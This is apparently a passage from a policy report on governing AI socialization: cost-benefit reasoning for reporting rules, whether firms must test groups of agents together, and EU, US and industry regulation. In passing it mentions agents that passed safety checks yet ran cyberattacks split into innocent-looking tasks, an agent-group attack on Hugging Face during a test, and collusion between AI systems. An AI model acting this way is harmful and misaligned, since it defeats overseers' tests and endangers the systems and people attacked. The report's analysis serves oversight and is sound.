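Suppose a reporting rule costs 10 million euros a year and a strict limit on deployment costs 200 million. If agent groups are dangerous, the rule would prevent 100 million euros of harm a year and the limit would prevent 400 million. The rule is then worth adopting if the probability that agent groups are dangerous is above 10 percent, and the limit is worth adopting if it is above 50 percent. At 30 percent, the rule would gain 20 million euros a year on average and the limit would lose 80 million.

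The reporting rule could also help the regulator learn whether the risk is real. If the reports settled that question, the regulator could adopt the limit if the risk was real and drop both rules if it was not. That would be worth 0.3 × 200 = 60 million a year on average, or 40 million more than keeping the reporting rule without learning anything. Real reports would settle less, but the calculation supports Casper and colleagues on reporting and the *Science* paper on costly restrictions. The exception is a harm so large or irreversible that even a small chance of it justifies a restriction.

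### Decisions that the evidence could affect

The table lists five decisions and what the evidence on AI socialization could reasonably support today.

| Decision | Most useful evidence | What it could support now |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Several social tests, compared with the previous version | Asking the developer to explain a large drop |
| Requiring group tests | Experiments on conventions, records of incidents | Testing and reporting |
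| Limiting companion products for minors | Trials with adults, surveys of teenagers | Temporary limits on particular features, with a study of their effects |
| Procurement | Tests in the buyer's own set-up | Minimum scores and advance notice of updates |
| Responding to an incident | Logs and transcripts | Cutting communication between agents while investigators work |

A buyer can act on weaker evidence than a regulator because the buyer's decision binds only itself. If a care home's minimum score is too strict, the home misses a good product, but others can still buy it. A regulator responding to an incident may also have to act on weak evidence because it may have only hours to decide, but a measure such as cutting a communication channel for a day is easy to reverse.

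The European Union is considering limits on companion products. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

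The proposal's test is dependency, which is easier to study than lasting harm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which tested only adults, warmth made people sadder to end conversations but had no detectable effect on their emotional health. The trial therefore gives some support to limiting very warm chatbots to prevent attachment, but much less to limiting them to prevent poor mental health.

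Roeingh asks how a company could test for harm that emerges only over time. With consent and supervision, it could switch off one companion-like feature for some of its teenage users, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest over several months. Limiting such features also has drawbacks. Most of the young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told no one, so the law should allow chatbots that give advice without posing as friends.

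### Should companies have to test groups of agents?

Suppose a regulator uses the five steps to decide on group tests. It narrows the question to whether a company that sells agents able to message one another must first test them together, in the set-up it will sell. The regulator compares a reporting rule, which requires the company to run the test and report the results, with a pass mark that the agents must reach before sale.

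For the reporting rule, the regulator asks for robust evidence that groups of agents behave in ways that single-agent tests miss, and for a plausible account of how that behavior could lead to serious harm. For the pass mark, it also asks for evidence that test results predict harm in use.

The experiments on conventions meet the requirement for robust evidence. Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both found group preferences that tests of single agents had not predicted. Bin Tareaf graded the formation of conventions as robust. His top tier also requires agents' behavior to match people's, but a regulator concerned with agents doesn't need that.

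The evidence of harm is more exploratory. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, give the example of agents that passed as safe but carried out cyberattacks by splitting them into innocent-looking tasks. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face proves that a group of agents can cause a serious incident, but a single case does not show how often this happens or whether a group test would have predicted it.

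The regulator therefore adopts the reporting rule and rejects the pass mark for now. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 products have a dangerous group tendency, and the test flags 70 percent of these but also 20 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 35 dangerous products and 190 harmless ones, so only 16 percent of the flagged products would be dangerous. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a closer look, but not if it keeps a product off the market. If the test flagged only 2 percent of harmless products, 65 percent of the flagged products would be dangerous, and a pass mark would be easier to defend.

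The rule also needs a minimum number of runs. If 20 runs go well, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same reasoning as for the shuttle launches. About 300 clean runs would bring that upper limit down to 1 percent, but a company whose customers run 1,000 such groups could still see ten failures. Companies would have to use the same model version, instructions, memory and tools as in the product, test the largest group they expect customers to run, and report how single agents did on the same tasks. They would also have to isolate the agents securely, since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

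A pre-sale test works best when one company controls all the agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* notes that failures can emerge between agents, beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. The report it introduces, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes singular governance, federated governance and open environments. Partner companies could run a joint test, but nobody can test an agent in advance against every unfamiliar agent it might encounter online. For open environments, the regulator would have to rely more on logs and incident reports.

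Finally, the regulator sets a revision date 18 months away and adopts two rules. If poor results predict incidents in at least three model families, it will consider setting a pass mark. If the test finds no serious problem in 300 products that tests of single agents missed, it will drop the requirement or replace the test. By the revision date, it should also know what the tests cost, which nobody can estimate well today.

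### What institutions can already use

The EU has the most developed evaluation duties. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice includes a documentation form for all general-purpose models and a safety and security chapter that, according to the European Commission, is relevant only to the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary but regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the Act.

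The safety chapter comes close to covering group behaviour but prescribes no group test. Its list of tendencies that can create systemic risk includes collusion between AI systems, poor coordination and conflict, and companies have to consider interactions with other models. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz call the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A group's ordinary conventions therefore matter only if they contribute to something on that scale. For effects on users, the chapter gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to a person's mental health.

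Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information, including extra questions about Article 55 for models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

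*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. It also reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions and AI agents in November as possible subjects for its future work. Neither subject has a test yet, and capacity may be the main limit. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter described in the newsletter asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies say about their own models.

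Recent amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. That helps with overseeing a group of agents from one developer, but a group from several companies could still fall under more than one authority.

In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's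 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The main duties in these laws do not include testing social or group behaviour. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. An attack by a group of agents could reach that threshold, but a chatbot that slowly makes its users lonelier would not. The Illinois audits could still help research on socialization if a developer's own framework included group tests, because an auditor could then check whether the developer had run them.

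Government institutes can develop tests without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that the company's work with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation improved its systems. That work focused on advanced capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI also lists what outside assessments should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and the evaluation harness. The list would cover much of what a conformity test needs, but it omits the number of agents and who could see whose messages. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz wrote in 2025 that institutes were starting to develop methods for testing interactions between agents.

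The Appia Foundation is an industry project to write specifications for conformity assessment, the process of checking whether a product meets a standard. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June with 13 named members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens. One layer of the specifications will set out requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check whether the requirements are met. When a supplier shows that a component meets the relevant criteria, its customers can reuse the evidence instead of testing the component again.

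Reuse would avoid much duplicated work on a model's documentation or security. But it works poorly for group behaviour, because evidence that each agent is safe alone does not show that the agents are safe together. Appia would need a separate module for groups, which assessors would repeat whenever a customer changed the mix of agents, the group's size or its instructions.

| Rule or body | Status in early December 2026 | Social or group behaviour |
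|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Code lists interactions as a source of risk; no set group test |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal | Emotional dependency among minors |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None among its main duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration open | None among its main duties |
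| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | None among its main duties |
| Government AI institutes | Testing models | Early work on methods for groups |
| Appia Foundation | Launched in June 2026 | None in its launch plans |

### The case against standardizing now

One objection is that a poor measure may become permanent. Once laws and contracts refer to a test, it is hard to change, and researchers may keep using it because old results would lose value if they switched.

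Setting deadlines too early also causes problems. The AI Act originally set an August 2026 deadline for many duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that lawmakers have moved it to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. They wanted to give businesses more time to apply the technical standards, many of which are still unfinished.

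Dated versions are the best safeguard. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes how they work for the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside systems. The version dated 28 July 2026 is incompatible with earlier ones, and developers can state which version they use. A law could likewise describe the purpose of a group test and let a technical body choose the version, with an expiry date. Incompatible software usually stops working, so someone notices, but scores from two versions of a group test can look comparable when they are not. The technical body should therefore run both versions on the same models before retiring the old one.

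Developers may also train models specifically to score well on the test. Hiding and changing the items helps, as it does for any battery, and a reporting rule gives companies less reason to cheat than a pass mark would. Regulators should also check what the test measures. Ren and colleagues (2024), cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many benchmarks meant to assess harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. Each year, a regulator could compare test results with later incidents and replace any test that doesn't predict them. Training for a test is not always bad, though. If training agents on hundreds of invented norms makes them better at recognizing unfamiliar ones, they have learned the skill the test is meant to measure.

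Large companies may shape the standards to suit themselves. Nemko Digital, a founding member of Appia, says that members write the specifications and that joining early is a chance to shape the criteria. Appia's working groups are open to every member, but all 13 named members are companies. A company that sells companion apps would have an interest in a narrow definition of dependency. Large companies can also influence standards by supplying most of the material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, describes information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

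Companies have the engineers, the logs and much of the practical experience, so excluding them would not solve this. Independent governance could instead limit their influence. Companies could contribute drafts and data but hold fewer than half the votes, and members would have to disclose their funding and publish dissenting opinions. Charities and university researchers would need payment for their time because, unlike large companies, they cannot send staff to every meeting. The AI Act's Advisory Forum offers a partial model. It has two co-chairs, one from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial views and one from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial ones.

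Outside groups can also write the first draft of guidance for developers. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) was written because little independent guidance exists on the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Developers do not have to follow its guidance, but a regulator could compare an industry draft with it and ask about the differences.

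The last objection is that a standard may treat one culture's norms as universal. Casper and colleagues note that Western debates about fairness often centre on race and gender, while caste, religion and language matter more in India than many Western researchers expect. The tests of everyday norms described earlier have American and Danish answer keys. If a global standard used either key, a model could lose points for behaviour that is considered polite in Jakarta.

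The best approach is to standardize the method but let the norms differ between communities. Each country or community could survey its own members with the same kind of questions, and a model would get a separate score for each community's norms. A company selling in Indonesia would report the Indonesian score rather than a worldwide average. Group tests should also vary the language, since Deck and colleagues got quite different results with Spanish personas than with English ones.

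Using several sets of norms still leaves some disputes unresolved. A national average can hide disagreement within the country, so surveys should also report the spread of answers and the results for minorities. Some widespread norms are also unjust, and a model should not earn points for enforcing caste discrimination even if most respondents approve of it. Regulators could exclude items that conflict with human rights law and publish the reason for each exclusion, so people who disagree can challenge it at the next revision.
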